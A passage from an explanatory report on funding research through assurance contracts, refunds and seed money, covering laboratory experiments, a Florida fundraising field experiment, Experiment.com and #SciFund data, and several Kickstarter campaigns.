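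Cadsby and Maynes explain both patterns by players' repeated attempts to get away with paying slightly less. When contributions are at risk, these attempts make the other players afraid of losing their money, and they stop contributing. With a guarantee, players still try to pay less, but the others can keep contributing without that fear.

The guarantee also raised contributions more when the threshold was higher. In the last five rounds, it added about 24 tokens to a group's contributions at the 50-token threshold and 60 at the 75-token threshold, after allowing for differences in rewards. At 25 tokens, a quarter of what the group had, it made no reliable difference. In later experiments that varied the players' budgets, a refund helped only when budgets were small relative to the threshold. That is discouraging for ordinary charity appeals, because the people on the mailing list could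 usually pay for the project many times over.

Large rewards could substitute for a guarantee, but not reliably. Two groups without a guarantee faced a 50-token threshold and a reward of 30 tokens per member, six times an equal share of the cost. One group reached the threshold 11 times. The other, in which two members gave nothing or nearly nothing throughout, reached it once. Letting players choose how much to give also helped, probably because it let them split the cost equally. When they had to give all ten tokens or none, no equal split could produce exactly 50.

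### How high to set the target, and what to do with a surplus

David Schmidtz, the philosopher who proposed the contract for AIDS research, tested his idea in the laboratory with the economists Mark Isaac and James Walker in 1989. Each group of four had to contribute a total of 108, 216 or 248 tokens, and any contributions above the target increased everyone's return. The size of the target made no difference by the later rounds when there was no money-back guarantee. Groups with a guarantee reached the middle target, and especially the highest, far more often.

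In 1992, Ramzi Suleiman and Amnon Rapoport seemed to find something different. They ran groups of five without a refund, at thresholds of 10, 15 and 20 tokens. According to Ledyard, contributions rose with the threshold, from 53 to 66 to 73 percent of what players had, but not by enough to stop groups from reaching it less often (85, 80 and 39 percent of the time).

Cadsby and Maynes worked out why the two experiments disagreed. In the 1989 game, raising the target also raised the gain for each player who shared the cost equally, from 5.4 tokens at the lowest target to 12.4 at the highest. In the 1992 game, the reward stayed fixed at ten tokens, so the gain fell from eight to six as the target rose. Neither experiment could separate the effect of the target from the effect of the gain. Cadsby and Maynes varied the two independently and found that a higher target hurts groups without a guarantee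 but has no significant effect on groups with one.

Croson and Marks (1999), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, studied how contributions vary with what they called the step return, which compares a public good's value to the whole group with the sum needed to provide it. They combined earlier experiments and ran new ones with low, medium and high step returns. People contributed more when the step return was higher.

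The study that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten donors has a step return of $1,000 divided by $800, or 1.25. The lowest step return in any of Cadsby and Maynes's sessions was about 1.33, in the 75-token groups, whose contributions hovered just under the threshold. A project can therefore be well worth doing and still benefit its supporters too little, relative to its cost, for a refund to get it funded. An organiser who can choose among several studies has a better chance with one worth three or four times its cost.

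Bagnoli and McKee's 1991 experiment is often cited in favour of refunds, but it can't show how much they helped, because every group was offered one. The groups played Bagnoli and Lipman's game, and their contributions totalled exactly the threshold 54 percent of the time. Several groups also played at once, which Cadsby and Maynes suspected could encourage them to compete.

In the most comparable games of Schmidtz and his colleagues, groups contributed exactly the threshold amount only 3 percent of the time. Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, attributed much of the gap between this result and Bagnoli and McKee's to different rebate rules. Refund rules cover money collected when a campaign fails, and rebate rules cover money left over when it succeeds. Contributors got nothing for a surplus in Bagnoli and McKee's games, while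 in those of Schmidtz and his colleagues it bought more of the public good.

Marks and Croson compared three rules for surplus contributions, all with a money-back guarantee, in groups of five that needed 125 tokens. The experimenters either discarded the surplus, returned it in proportion to what people had given, or used it for more of the public good. Groups hit the threshold exactly most often when the surplus was discarded, because overshooting was then most costly. This is a good result for the theory, but a fundraiser would rather have too much than exactly enough, and total contributions were highest when the surplus bought more of the public good. Niagara Mohawk, a power company in New York State, used a similar arrangement in 1995, when it invited customers to pay a fixed extra sum each month towards a renewable energy project. It promised refunds if too few joined, and set aside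 any surplus for a purpose such as planting trees.

### Three thousand letters in Florida

Laboratory players know what the public good is worth to them, because the experimenter pays them that amount. Donors to research have to judge its worth for themselves, usually with little idea of what anyone else will do. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested refunds with real donors. The University of Central Florida let them run part of the fundraising for its new Center for Environmental Policy Analysis as an experiment.

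They bought the addresses of 3,000 households in central Florida with incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity, and divided them at random into six groups of 500. They asked each group to pay for a different $3,000 computer for the centre's researchers. The letters, sent around the start of December 1999, differed in only two ways. The first was the amount of seed money, meaning funds already secured and announced before the public is asked to give. The stated amount was 10, 33 or 67 percent of the price, leaving $2,700, $2,000 or $1,000 to raise. The second was what would happen to donations if the group fell short. Half the groups read that the centre would put the money towards its other running costs, and half read "we will refund your donation to you". Any surplus would go to the centre's other needs.

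| Seed money | Still to raise | Refund offered | Donors | Total given | Average gift | Kept by the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | No | 17 | $202 | $11.88 | $202 |
| 10% | $2,700 | Yes | 20 | $379 | $18.95 | $0 |
| 33% | $2,000 | No | 33 | $805 | $24.39 | $805 |
| 33% | $2,000 | Yes | 31 | $863 | $27.84 | $0 |
| 67% | $1,000 | No | 42 | $1,485 | $35.36 | $1,485 |
| 67% | $1,000 | Yes | 40 | $1,775 | $44.38 | $1,775 |

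Only the two groups with 67 percent seed money reached their targets, and they overshot by a wide margin.

Seed money made by far the larger difference. The two groups with 10 percent gave a total of $581, and the two with 67 percent gave $3,260, nearly six times as much. The share of households that gave rose from 3.7 percent to 8.2 percent, and the average gift was larger. The number of gifts under $10 fell from 21 to 6, while the number over $20 rose from 13 to 69. List and Lucking-Reiley had half expected that extra seed money would mostly attract small gifts from people who would otherwise have given nothing.

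The refund groups gave $3,017, 21 percent more than the $2,492 from the other groups. The number of donors was almost the same, 91 with the refund and 92 without, so the whole difference came from larger gifts, which averaged about $33 with the refund and $27 without.

The evidence that refunds raise gifts is weaker than the evidence for seed money. The difference in average gift was not significant by the usual 5 percent standard at any of the three levels of seed money. It was significant only when List and Lucking-Reiley combined the three comparisons, where a difference that large had a 2.6 percent probability of arising by chance. The result also depends heavily on one household, which sent $250 in the refund group with 67 percent seed money. Nobody else in the experiment gave more than $100. Without that cheque, the refund groups would have been 11 percent ahead instead of 21.

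The refund also never changed whether the centre could buy a computer. At each level of seed money, the groups with and without a refund either both succeeded or both failed. In Bagnoli and Lipman's theory, a refund leads to larger gifts because it moves a group from failure to success. Here people gave somewhat more with a refund, even though it never changed the outcome.

Florida donors who weren't offered a refund may also have had little to lose. Without a refund, a laboratory player whose group falls short loses the whole contribution, but a Florida donor's money would still go to the centre, though not for a computer. List and Lucking-Reiley thought this made it harder for a refund to show any effect. A refund might matter more for a clinical trial that is useless half-finished, if the fundraiser has no other use for the money.

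Free riding was still widespread. In the most successful group, 460 of the 500 households gave nothing, although an average of $2 per household would have been enough to buy the computer. The charitable cause probably affected donations more than the terms of the letter did. Two weeks earlier, List and Lucking-Reiley had written to another 3,000 households from the same list on behalf of a charity that helps veterans go to college. That appeal raised $188, although it offered $2,400 in lottery prizes.

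### What a refund costs the fundraiser

The refund groups gave more, $3,017 against $2,492 from the other three groups, but the centre returned $1,242 to donors in the two refund groups that missed their targets. That left it with $1,775. It kept all the money from the other groups, although two of them had also missed their targets. The centre would have had more usable money if it had never offered a refund.

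Suppose a campaign without a refund would collect $100 and keep it whether or not it reaches the target, and a campaign with one would collect $121 but keep it only if it reaches the target. If the refund doesn't change the odds of success, offering it brings in more on average only when those odds are better than about 83 percent. If the increase is 11 percent, as it is without the $250 cheque, the odds must be better than 90 percent. The threshold is lower if money from a failed campaign is worth less to the fundraiser. If a dollar for general running costs is worth half as much as a dollar for the computer, the 83 percent threshold falls to about 70 percent.

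Offering a refund therefore suits a fundraiser who is already fairly sure of succeeding. Donors would like the offer most when success is doubtful, which is when it costs the fundraiser most. A voluntary offer is a slight sign that the fundraiser expects to succeed, because one who expects to fail has a reason not to make it.

The 51 households that got their cheques back still had the $1,242 and could give it to something else. The centre lost money that people had offered for a computer and that it would have spent on something they hadn't chosen. The donations it kept fell more than $1,000 short of the cost of the mailing list, printing, postage and labour. List and Lucking-Reiley considered this better than average for a first letter to strangers, since charities usually make their money from the people who give again the next year.

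### Why seed money works

Fundraisers have long relied on seed money. One manual advises them not to go public until they have pledges for 40 to 50 percent of the goal, and experts James Andreoni consulted suggested between 20 and 40 percent. List and Lucking-Reiley found no measurement of seed money's effect earlier than their own.

Andreoni gave a theoretical reason for it in 1998. If a project needs a minimum sum, everybody giving nothing can be a Nash equilibrium, because nobody is willing to pay the whole sum alone. Seed money reduces the amount left to raise. The two neighbours each value a $100 streetlight at $60. If a sponsor puts in $45, either neighbour would rather pay the remaining $55 than go without the light, so giving nothing is no longer an equilibrium. For the ten donors and their $800 study, the sponsor would have to put in more than $700 to have the same effect.

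The Florida results fit the prediction that seed money raises giving, but they don't fit the explanation very well. In Andreoni's model, donations should jump from zero to the full amount once the seed money passes a critical level. In Florida they rose steadily, from an average of $291 per group to $834 to $1,630, and the groups with little seed money gave something even though they fell far short of the full amount. It is also unclear whether any household would have paid the remaining $1,000 alone, even with 67 percent seed money, since the largest gift was $250.

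According to Bagnoli and Lipman, a refund alone rules out the outcome where nobody gives, so seed money should add nothing when donors are promised a refund. Yet raising the seed money from 10 to 67 percent brought in $1,396 more in the refund groups and $1,283 more in the others. List and Lucking-Reiley concluded that Andreoni's model may correctly predict the effect of seed money but give the wrong reason for it.

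Part of the answer may be that donors had only a rough idea of what others would give. A household that knew its group would raise $379 of the $2,700 it needed would have had no reason to send a cheque that was certain to come back. For donors who were unsure, the likelihood of success would rise gradually with the seed money, making a gift more worth the trouble of writing the cheque. Donations also rose gradually.

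Lise Vesterlund suggested in 1999 that donors take early gifts as evidence of a charity's quality. Someone who hasn't heard of a new research centre can reasonably assume that whoever gave $2,000 has looked into it. This would work with or without a refund, and it seems especially relevant to research, which outsiders find hard to assess. Vesterlund's model allows for only a good charity or a bad one, so it can't produce a steady rise either, though List and Lucking-Reiley thought a version with more grades of quality might. Donors may also take large early gifts as a guide to how much they should give, although they could just as well conclude that less is now needed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

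The Florida experiment also can't show what happens without seed money, because every group had some. *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods* (2016) reports a field experiment with the Australian charity Life Goes On. Without seed money, offering refunds and rebates increased both the share of people who gave and the average gift. The Florida refund increased only the size of gifts, so refunds may help more when a campaign has no early backers.

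Each extra dollar of seed money in Florida drew about 79 cents more from the public, the reverse of crowding out. One likely reason is that the money went towards a single computer with a fixed price, so it brought the purchase closer instead of making the next gift less necessary. List and Lucking-Reiley expected the effect to turn negative as seed money approached the full price. They also pointed out that the extra gifts wouldn't have covered the extra seed money if the fundraiser had supplied it. But seed money also pays for part of the computer, so a sponsor who already wanted the centre to have one got about 79 cents in extra gifts for each additional dollar. The sponsor still has to be willing to give first.

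## Experiment.com: research paid for by the crowd

The University of Central Florida kept its refund promise by sending back 51 gifts. All-or-nothing crowdfunding gives backers the same protection more cheaply, because the site charges them only if pledges reach a target by a deadline. Experiment.com, which opened in May 2012 under the name Microryza, uses this rule to fund scientific research.

### How a campaign works

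A researcher writes a public page with a research question, a budget and a target. Staff check that the question is clear and that the researcher has the expertise to answer it, as Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi (2019) explain in *Crowdfunding scientific research*. Academics who work with people or other vertebrates also need approval from an ethics board. The campaign then usually runs for 30 to 45 days.

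Before launch, staff talk the researcher through the rules. Experiment's *Review call contents* (2019) gives the example of a campaign with a $4,850 target and 30 days to reach it. If the campaign reaches its target, the site charges the backers the day after it ends. According to Lab Manager's *A Look at Science-Specific Crowdfunding Sites*, successful campaigns pay the site 5 percent and the payment processor another 3 to 5 percent, so a $3,500 target yields about $3,200.

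Backers can follow the project through "lab notes", but they usually get nothing tangible. Only 11 percent of the campaigns that Sauermann and colleagues studied offered a reward, such as a laboratory visit or the right to name a shark. Kickstarter, a general crowdfunding site, works more like the eighteenth-century book subscription, because many of its backers are ordering a product in advance.

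Experiment's rule is an assurance contract whose threshold is a sum of money rather than a number of payers, and people can give as much as they like. It is closer to Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight collection than to a contract that everyone must sign. For the ten donors and their $800 study, one honest holdout can't block the project because somebody else can give more, and nobody has a fixed share to pay.

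Backers can also see how much a campaign has raised so far, which the theory leaves out. Someone who wants the study but would rather not pay therefore has a reason to wait. They can check on the last day and give $20 if the campaign has raised $780 of its $800 goal, or nothing if it has already reached $800 and the study will happen without them.

The researcher chooses the target, and has a reason to choose a low one. Experiment's *Funding goals for successful campaigns* advised researchers to balance the budget they need against what they think their audience will give, which has nothing to do with what the research costs. Lab Manager's *Running a Successful Crowdfunding Campaign* describes a palaeontology institute that raised $41,827 for a field expedition, 2,707 percent of its goal. The goal must have been about $1,545, so reaching it is very unlikely to have decided whether the expedition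 went ahead.

### What 725 campaigns raised

Sauermann and colleagues studied 725 campaigns whose outcome was known by August 2015. The median target was $3,500, and 48 percent of campaigns reached their targets. The successful campaigns raised $4.37 million in total, but a single campaign seeking a cure for the rare Batten disease raised more than $2.6 million, about 60 percent of the total. Without it, the average successful campaign raised about $5,000.

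The 48 percent success rate was higher than the rates for applications to the two main American public funders of research at the time, 23 percent at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 16 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The comparison overstates crowdfunding's advantage, because researchers on Experiment can improve their chances by asking for less. Sauermann and colleagues' estimates imply that, among otherwise similar campaigns, one with twice the target attracted about 56 percent more in pledges, but its odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) were about a quarter lower.

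Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what the refund rule cost researchers. The average campaign attracted $6,358 in pledges, or about $4.6 million across all 725. Subtracting the $4.37 million raised by successful campaigns leaves only about $240,000 for the 380 or so that failed, roughly $600 each, so few of them can have come close to their targets. The laboratory groups in Cadsby and Maynes's experiments often stayed just under the threshold, but on a public page a researcher's relatives can see that $200 is missing and pay it. The rule released backers from only about 5 percent of what they pledged, whereas the Florida centre returned 41 percent of what its refund groups gave.

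Most of the failed campaigns seem to have attracted very little interest in the first place, which a refund promise can't cure.

### Who succeeds

Campaigns with a woman as the first-listed researcher succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for those with a man listed first. The women's campaigns had a lower median target ($3,015 versus $3,948) and higher median pledges ($1,506 versus $880). The gap in the odds of success hardly changed when Sauermann and colleagues controlled for field, seniority and type of project.

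Students below doctoral level succeeded 61 percent of the time, and associate and full professors 33 percent. Students asked for less money, which explains part of the gap, but after accounting for that, their odds of success were still nearly three times the professors'. Backers may like helping someone at the start of a career. Students may also have more time to run a campaign, and professors who try crowdfunding may be bringing ideas that grant agencies have already rejected. Sauermann and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart.

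Publication records matter a great deal in grant applications but had little to do with whether campaigns succeeded. Campaigns that listed particular papers were no more likely to reach their targets, although they raised somewhat more money. Campaigns that only mentioned or linked to a publication record had about half the odds of success of those that didn't mention one. The odds were nearly four times as high for campaigns that posted lab notes before the deadline, 2.7 times as high for those with endorsements and 2.3 times as high for those with rewards, as for campaigns without them. These associations don't show that posting a lab note brings in money, since researchers who write one are probably also writing to everybody they know.

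Journalists responded to different things than the crowd did. Campaigns that listed particular papers had two to four times the odds of reporting press coverage, while lab notes and rewards made little or no difference. Sauermann and colleagues had no expert ratings of the projects, so they could only suggest that the crowd judges research differently from people with more training.

### How this compares with a grant

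According to IDT, a company that sells synthetic DNA, Experiment had helped fund 941 projects with pledges of $9.2 million by August 2020, and just under half of all campaigns had succeeded.

Public grants are much larger. Scientific American's *U.S. Budget Cuts Are Robbing Early-Career Scientists of Their Future* cites a count of the grants that the US government had terminated by mid-June 2025. The 1,669 NSF grants were worth $1.5 billion, an average of about $900,000, and the 2,482 NIH grants were worth $8.7 billion, an average of about $3.5 million. Terminated grants may not be typical, but the difference in size is too big for that to matter much. All the money Experiment's campaigns had raised in eight years would have paid for about ten of those NSF grants, or fewer than three of the NIH ones.

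The money also buys different things. The average campaign budgeted 60 percent for equipment, materials and services, 16 percent for travel, and only 3 percent for the salaries of the people running it. Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi (2018), in *Crowdfunding Scientific Research*, the working paper that preceded their article, classed 16 percent of the campaigns as pilot studies, which researchers use to collect the early data that grant agencies want to see. Rosalyn Abbott of Carnegie Mellon University raised money from 61 backers, and Experiment quotes her as saying that the preliminary data went into an application that won $600,000 from the NSF. The site chose that example to advertise itself, and it gives no figure for how often pilot studies lead to grants.

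### Gifts to a friend, or payments for a public good?

A campaign can succeed without solving the free-rider problem if its backers have private reasons to give. Sauermann and colleagues' interviews with the site's managers and with researchers suggested that friends and family make up more than half of backers on average. Experiment tells researchers that in a typical successful $4,000 campaign, 70 percent of donations come from their own networks and 30 percent from strangers. It also expects about one visitor in a hundred to pledge and the average pledge to be between $25 and $100, with strangers giving less than acquaintances. If friends give $100 and strangers $25, that campaign needs 28 friends and 48 strangers, and the strangers' pledges would take about 4,800 page visits.

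The all-or-nothing rule gives a self-interested stranger very little reason to be one of the 48. Suppose the stranger thinks other people's pledges are equally likely to total any amount from nothing to $8,000. A $25 pledge then decides the outcome only if the others end up less than $25 short of $4,000, which has a probability of about 0.3 percent. The site collects the $25 whenever the campaign succeeds, about half the time, so the pledge costs about $12.50 on average. It is worth making only if the stranger values the study at around $4,000, which is nearly enough to justify paying for all of it alone.

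Backers get their money back in the half of cases where a campaign fails, so the remaining problem is free riding. Anyone who pledges $25 without valuing the study at thousands of dollars must be enjoying something else, such as the act of giving, a link with the researcher or following the work. The same is true of someone who gives $100 to a niece's study of oak trees. The niece gets her field season whatever the donor's motive, but her success isn't evidence that people who benefit from findings about oaks will pay for them.

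Friends' gifts help strangers, though. In Physics Today's *Scientists experiment with crowdfunding*, David Marlett, founder of the National Crowdfunding Association, says that a campaign that gets 35 percent of its goal from friends, family and community has an 80 to 85 percent chance of success. Early gifts from friends then work like seed money, although the pattern could also arise because popular researchers do better at every stage. The site's managers told Sauermann and colleagues that friends may also deter fraud, since a swindler would struggle to get enough of them to pay first.

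Some campaigns probably collect from the people who would benefit. The few families affected by a rare disease have a strong interest in research on it, which may be part of why the Batten disease campaign raised so much. A single family might value such a study at its full cost.

Institutions also give through the site. Its nonprofit arm, the Experiment Foundation, runs grants with companies, charities and individual donors, and has backed 304 projects. Of nine that Experiment lists on the foundation's profile, eight finished with between 100 and 104 percent of their goals, which ranged from $500 to $10,000. Bagnoli and Lipman's theory predicts that gifts will add up to the threshold exactly, but the same pattern would appear if a single institution topped up the total. One shark study met its goal with four backers, few enough for each to know that their money mattered. With so few backers,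 the site works more like a small grant agency.

### Crowdfunding without the refund

Before most of these campaigns, a group of scientists organised a crowdfunding experiment called the #SciFund Challenge. *To Crowdfund Research, Scientists Must Build an Audience for Their Work* (Byrnes, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2014) describes three rounds in 2011 and 2012, in which 159 projects raised $252,811 from about 3,900 donors. The projects used a site called RocketHub, which paid researchers whatever they had raised even if they missed their targets, so the campaigns were not assurance contracts.

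| Round | Projects | Median target | Median raised | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2011 | 49 | $3,500 | $1,104 | 20% |
| May 2012 | 75 | $2,000 | $1,046 | 44% |
| November–December 2012 | 35 | $2,500 | $1,440 | 46% |

After the first round, the organisers strongly advised people to lower their targets. The success rate more than doubled in the second round, but the typical project raised slightly less. A success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much money a fundraising method brings in.

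The RocketHub sums are also close to the median pledges on Experiment, $880 for men and $1,506 for women, although only Experiment promised not to charge anyone if a campaign failed. If that promise mattered a lot to donors, the medians should be further apart. This is weak evidence, because the researchers on the two sites differed in their fields, their training and the years in which they asked for money. Randomly assigning campaigns to one rule or the other would settle the question.

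#SciFund also offers a rough test of whether people give because their money is needed. A donor who cared only about getting the project funded would stop once it had reached its target. In the first round, a project gained about one contributor for every 108 page views before it reached its target, and one for every 21 afterwards. In later rounds the difference was smaller and could have been chance, but people were at least as willing to give to a project that had already succeeded. Popular projects may have attracted keener visitors, and researchers could still use the extra money, so this doesn't rule out a concern for results. It does fit badly with the idea that donors weigh up whether they are pivotal.

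Byrnes and colleagues concluded that researchers need to build an audience before they ask for money. Each extra contributor brought in about $55, so researchers mainly needed to get people to look at the page. In the later rounds, each person a researcher emailed was associated with about 1.7 more page views, and each press contact with about 93 more. A large Twitter following helped only if the researcher also tweeted often. When asked what had worked, 36 percent of the researchers mentioned gifts from family and friends, and the same share mentioned personal networks.

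A project can raise money without an exciting subject. In UC Santa Barbara's *Crowdfunding 101*, Jarrett Byrnes recalls raising enough for a research cruise to study measurement error in surveys of kelp forests. But building an audience takes years of unpaid work. Jai Ranganathan, who organised #SciFund with Byrnes, thought that even scientists with large followings might raise only tens of thousands of dollars a year, much less than most laboratories need.

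### Turning to the public in 2025 and 2026

The cuts to American research funding that began in January 2025 gave many more scientists a reason to try crowdfunding. By the end of that month, Zen Faulkes, a co-author of the #SciFund study, had recommended in NeuroDojo's *With funding under assault, time to revisit science crowdfunding* (2025) that researchers reconsider it as one of several sources of income they should have. Nordic Life Science's *Scientists Fighting Back* reports that the government cut or put on hold about 7,800 NIH and NSF grants in 2025, at a cost of nearly $30 billion. That sum is more than 3,000 times what Experiment's campaigns had raised by August 2020.

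*US scientists adapt after the Trump administration's funding blows* (Grumke, 2026) describes a lake scientist named North who lost federal funding for several projects and now has a donation button on her website for the first time. A donation button has no threshold and no refund. A homeowners' association also pays her to check its private lake. Such associations usually charge their members compulsory dues, which makes the arrangement similar to the "fair share" rule in Dawes and colleagues' experiment.

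Long-running studies are especially exposed. In June 2026, almost 1,000 members of scientific societies in ecology, evolution and marine science answered a survey, and for the second year respondents reported disruption to long-term monitoring (American Society of Naturalists, *2026 July Survey*, 2026). The societies sent the survey to tens of thousands of people, and those with bad news may have been more likely to reply.

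One such study, begun in 1962 at the Rocky Mountain Biological Laboratory in Colorado, has followed families of yellow-bellied marmots, which are large ground squirrels, for eleven generations. In 2000, researchers there reported that the marmots were coming out of hibernation 38 days earlier than they had 23 years before. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA marmot research lab turns to OnlyFans after funding cuts* (2026) reported that Daniel Blumstein's laboratory at UCLA opened an account called OnlyMarms on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, after the NSF turned down the lab's requests for renewed funding.

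*生物学教授为筹经费开设OnlyFans，靠发这些东西救活了科研团队* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the account is free to follow and asks for tips. About 2,000 subscribers had brought in around $6,000 after OnlyFans took its 20 percent cut, but the project needs $75,000 to $100,000 a year. In late July, anonymous internet users launched $OnlyMarms, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke), and gave the project all the trading fees, which came to more than $88,000 in two weeks. With direct donations, the total passed $100,000, enough for another year.

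The project did have a natural threshold, because a field season costs a certain amount and nobody can collect a missing year of data later. But if an all-or-nothing campaign for $75,000 had drawn only the $6,000 in tips, the researchers would have received nothing. Without such a campaign, the tippers risked giving too little to keep the study going, and the memecoin happened to make up the difference.

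The coin avoided the free-rider problem rather than solving it. Traders paid a fee on every purchase and sale, whether or not they cared about marmots, and some presumably hoped to make a profit. The chance to speculate worked like the private benefits Mancur Olson described, such as cheap insurance. The fees depend on people continuing to trade, which nobody has promised to do.

Julien Martin of the University of Ottawa, who runs the project with Blumstein, at first thought the coin was a scam. Martin would now like to see a similar coin support other research, but says that such money can't replace stable federal funding and that other projects could hardly repeat the success, because it came from being the first to try it. Martin's next goal is $300,000, enough to support one doctoral student for four years.

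## Three Kickstarter campaigns and what happened after the money was paid

An assurance contract protects backers only until the campaign ends. After that, they depend on the fundraiser to do the work. Three Kickstarter campaigns for research or research tools reached their targets between 2013 and 2016, but only one delivered what it had promised.

| | Tabby's Star | Glowing Plant | ARKYD |
|---|---|---|---|
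| Campaign | May–June 2016 | April–June 2013 | May–June 2013 |
| Target | $100,000 | $65,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Raised | $107,421 | $484,013 | $1,505,366 |
| Backers | 1,762 | 8,433 | About 17,600 |
| Promise | A year of telescope time to watch one star | Seeds for a plant that glows in the dark, in mid-2014 | A space telescope for public use, in 2015 |
| Outcome | Observations until December 2017, first paper in January 2018 | No glowing plants; the money had run out by April 2017 | The company gave up in May 2016 and offered full refunds |

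### Telescope time for Tabby's Star

The star KIC 8462852, nicknamed after the astronomer Tabetha Boyajian, sometimes dims for days at a time, once by 22 percent. NASA's Kepler space telescope watched it from 2009 to 2013. The dips took up less than 5 percent of that time and came at irregular intervals. The mystery became famous when people speculated that an enormous alien structure was passing in front of the star. To find the cause, astronomers had to measure a dip in several colours while it was happening.

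Choi reports in *Alien Megastructure?* that telescope time usually goes to safe proposals with quick returns, so Boyajian's team turned to the public. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Kickstarter Campaign for KIC 8462852* (2016), $100,000 would pay for the Las Cumbres Observatory, a private network of telescopes around the world, to watch the star for two hours a night for a year, or about $137 an hour. The network had already donated 200 hours.

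The campaign only just succeeded. Firstpost reported that more than half the money came in the last week, and Popular Science's *'Alien Megastructure' Star Kickstarter Just Met Its Goal* reported that the last $10,000 came within a few hours of the deadline. Backers may have been waiting to see whether the project needed them, or they may have just procrastinated.

For 14 months from March 2016, the network recorded no dip deeper than 1 percent. Then, on 18 May 2017, the star dimmed, and the team alerted other observatories. *The First Post-Kepler Brightness Dips of KIC 8462852* (Boyajian, Alonso and colleagues, 2018) describes four dips that year, each between 1 and 2.5 percent deep, whose names the backers voted on. During the first dip, the star lost about twice as much blue light as far-red light. A planet or an alien structure would block both almost equally, so the most likely cause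 was very fine dust, although the measurements didn't rule out changes in the star itself.

### The plant that didn't glow

The Glowing Plant team wanted to add genes for making light to a small relative of mustard. The campaign offered seeds to American backers who gave $40, according to its text as copied by the blog Ciencia en Canoa (2013). It passed its $65,000 target within three days (Kicktraq, *Glowing Plants*). The team then promised a glowing rose as well if pledges passed $400,000, which they did.

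*Whatever Happened to the Glowing Plant Kickstarter?*, in *The Atlantic*, describes how the project ended. A plant needed six new genes to glow well, and the researchers never managed to insert all six at once. Their best plants glowed very dimly. Antony Evans, who ran the project, set up a company that tried to pay for the work by selling moss engineered to smell of patchouli, but the last batch was contaminated and the company ran out of money.

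The team raised more than seven times its $65,000 target and still couldn't make the glowing plant, so reaching the target did not mean that the project could succeed. Nobody could have sold Evans such a plant, whereas a shop will supply Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight at a known price.

The number of backers also didn't show whether the plan would work. Many scientists doubted the timetable, but a backer would have needed some knowledge of plant genetics to judge it, and few people would study the subject before spending $40. *The Limits of Crowdfunding with Common Values* (Ellman and Hurkens, 2025) analyses campaigns whose backers can pay to learn what a project is worth. If learning costs more than a certain amount, no backer does it, and crowdfunding has no advantage over an ordinary investment contract. This result is discouraging for research projects, which outsiders often find hard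 to judge.

### A space telescope that needed other investors

Planetary Resources, a company that hoped to mine asteroids, offered the public a share in one of its ARKYD telescopes. Backers could choose targets for it, and for $25 they could get a "space selfie", a photograph of their picture displayed on a screen outside the telescope with the Earth behind it. When the campaign had raised two-thirds of its goal, The Space Review reported that more than 2,800 people had pledged at the $25 level and 17 had pledged $10,000 each. The day after the campaign closed, Planetary Resources (2013) announced that the telescope was "a go for launch".

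Nearly three years later, the company cancelled the project. Robertson's *Asteroid mining company Planetary Resources kills 'space selfie' project* reports the company's explanation that public interest had not brought in outside investment. So the $1 million target had never been enough to pay for the telescope, and the company had hoped that a successful campaign would persuade investors to cover the rest. According to *'Space Selfies' Scrapped, But Asteroid Mining Company Raises $21M*, investors did give it $21 million, but for observing the Earth.

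Planetary Resources chose to refund its backers, and it could do so because it had money. Kickstarter's rules didn't cause the refund. Its spokesman told GeekWire that the site encourages refunds and that some projects will always fail. The backers had in effect given the company an interest-free loan of $1.5 million.

### Strausz's model: a target reveals demand

Once paid, a fundraiser may make less effort or keep the money, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *A Theory of Crowdfunding* (2017), Strausz worked out how much of this problem a campaign can control. Strausz also raised money for the work from 35 backers on Kickstarter.

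In the model, an entrepreneur with no savings wants to develop a product and doesn't know how many people will buy it. A bank deciding whether to lend the development cost wouldn't know either, so it might fund a product that nobody wants or turn down a good one. An all-or-nothing campaign solves this problem because only people who want the product pledge, and the project goes ahead only if enough of them do. The product is a private good, so nobody can free ride.

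Suppose up to 100 people might want a laboratory kit, and each person who wants one would pay $100 for it. Developing the kit costs $4,000, and making each one costs another $20. Each buyer therefore contributes $80 towards development, so the kit is worth developing if at least 50 people want it. Without moral hazard, the right target is 50 pledges, or $5,000.

Now suppose the entrepreneur can abandon the project and keep half of the money received so far, losing the other half to fines or to covering it up. The table compares the profit from delivering the kits with the gain from abandoning the project under two payment schedules. In the first, the site hands over all the pledges at once. In the second, it hands over only the $4,000 for development and pays the rest on delivery.

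| Buyers | Pledges | Profit from delivering | Gain from running, if paid at once | Gain from running, if paid in two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $5,000 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| 60 | $6,000 | $800 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 75 | $7,500 | $2,000 | $3,750 | $2,000 |
| 90 | $9,000 | $3,200 | $4,500 | $2,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |

If the site pays the entrepreneur in full at once, running off with the money is always better for the entrepreneur than delivering, even with 100 buyers. Backers who understand this won't pledge, and a useful kit doesn't get made. If the site defers part of the payment, delivering is at least as good as running once there are 75 buyers. In general, the smallest safe number of buyers is (1 + *α*) times the efficient number, where *α* is the share of the money that the entrepreneur can keep after running. Here *α* is one half, so the target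 rises from 50 buyers to 75. As a result, kits with 50 to 74 buyers don't get made, although they would be worth making.

Strausz found that the site can recover some of these lost projects by telling the entrepreneur less. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 60 or 90 buyers. An entrepreneur who learns that there are 60 will run off with the money. But if the site reveals only that pledges have reached a target of 60, the entrepreneur expects 75 buyers and a profit of $2,000, which is just enough to make delivering as good as running.

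### Later sales as a deferred payment

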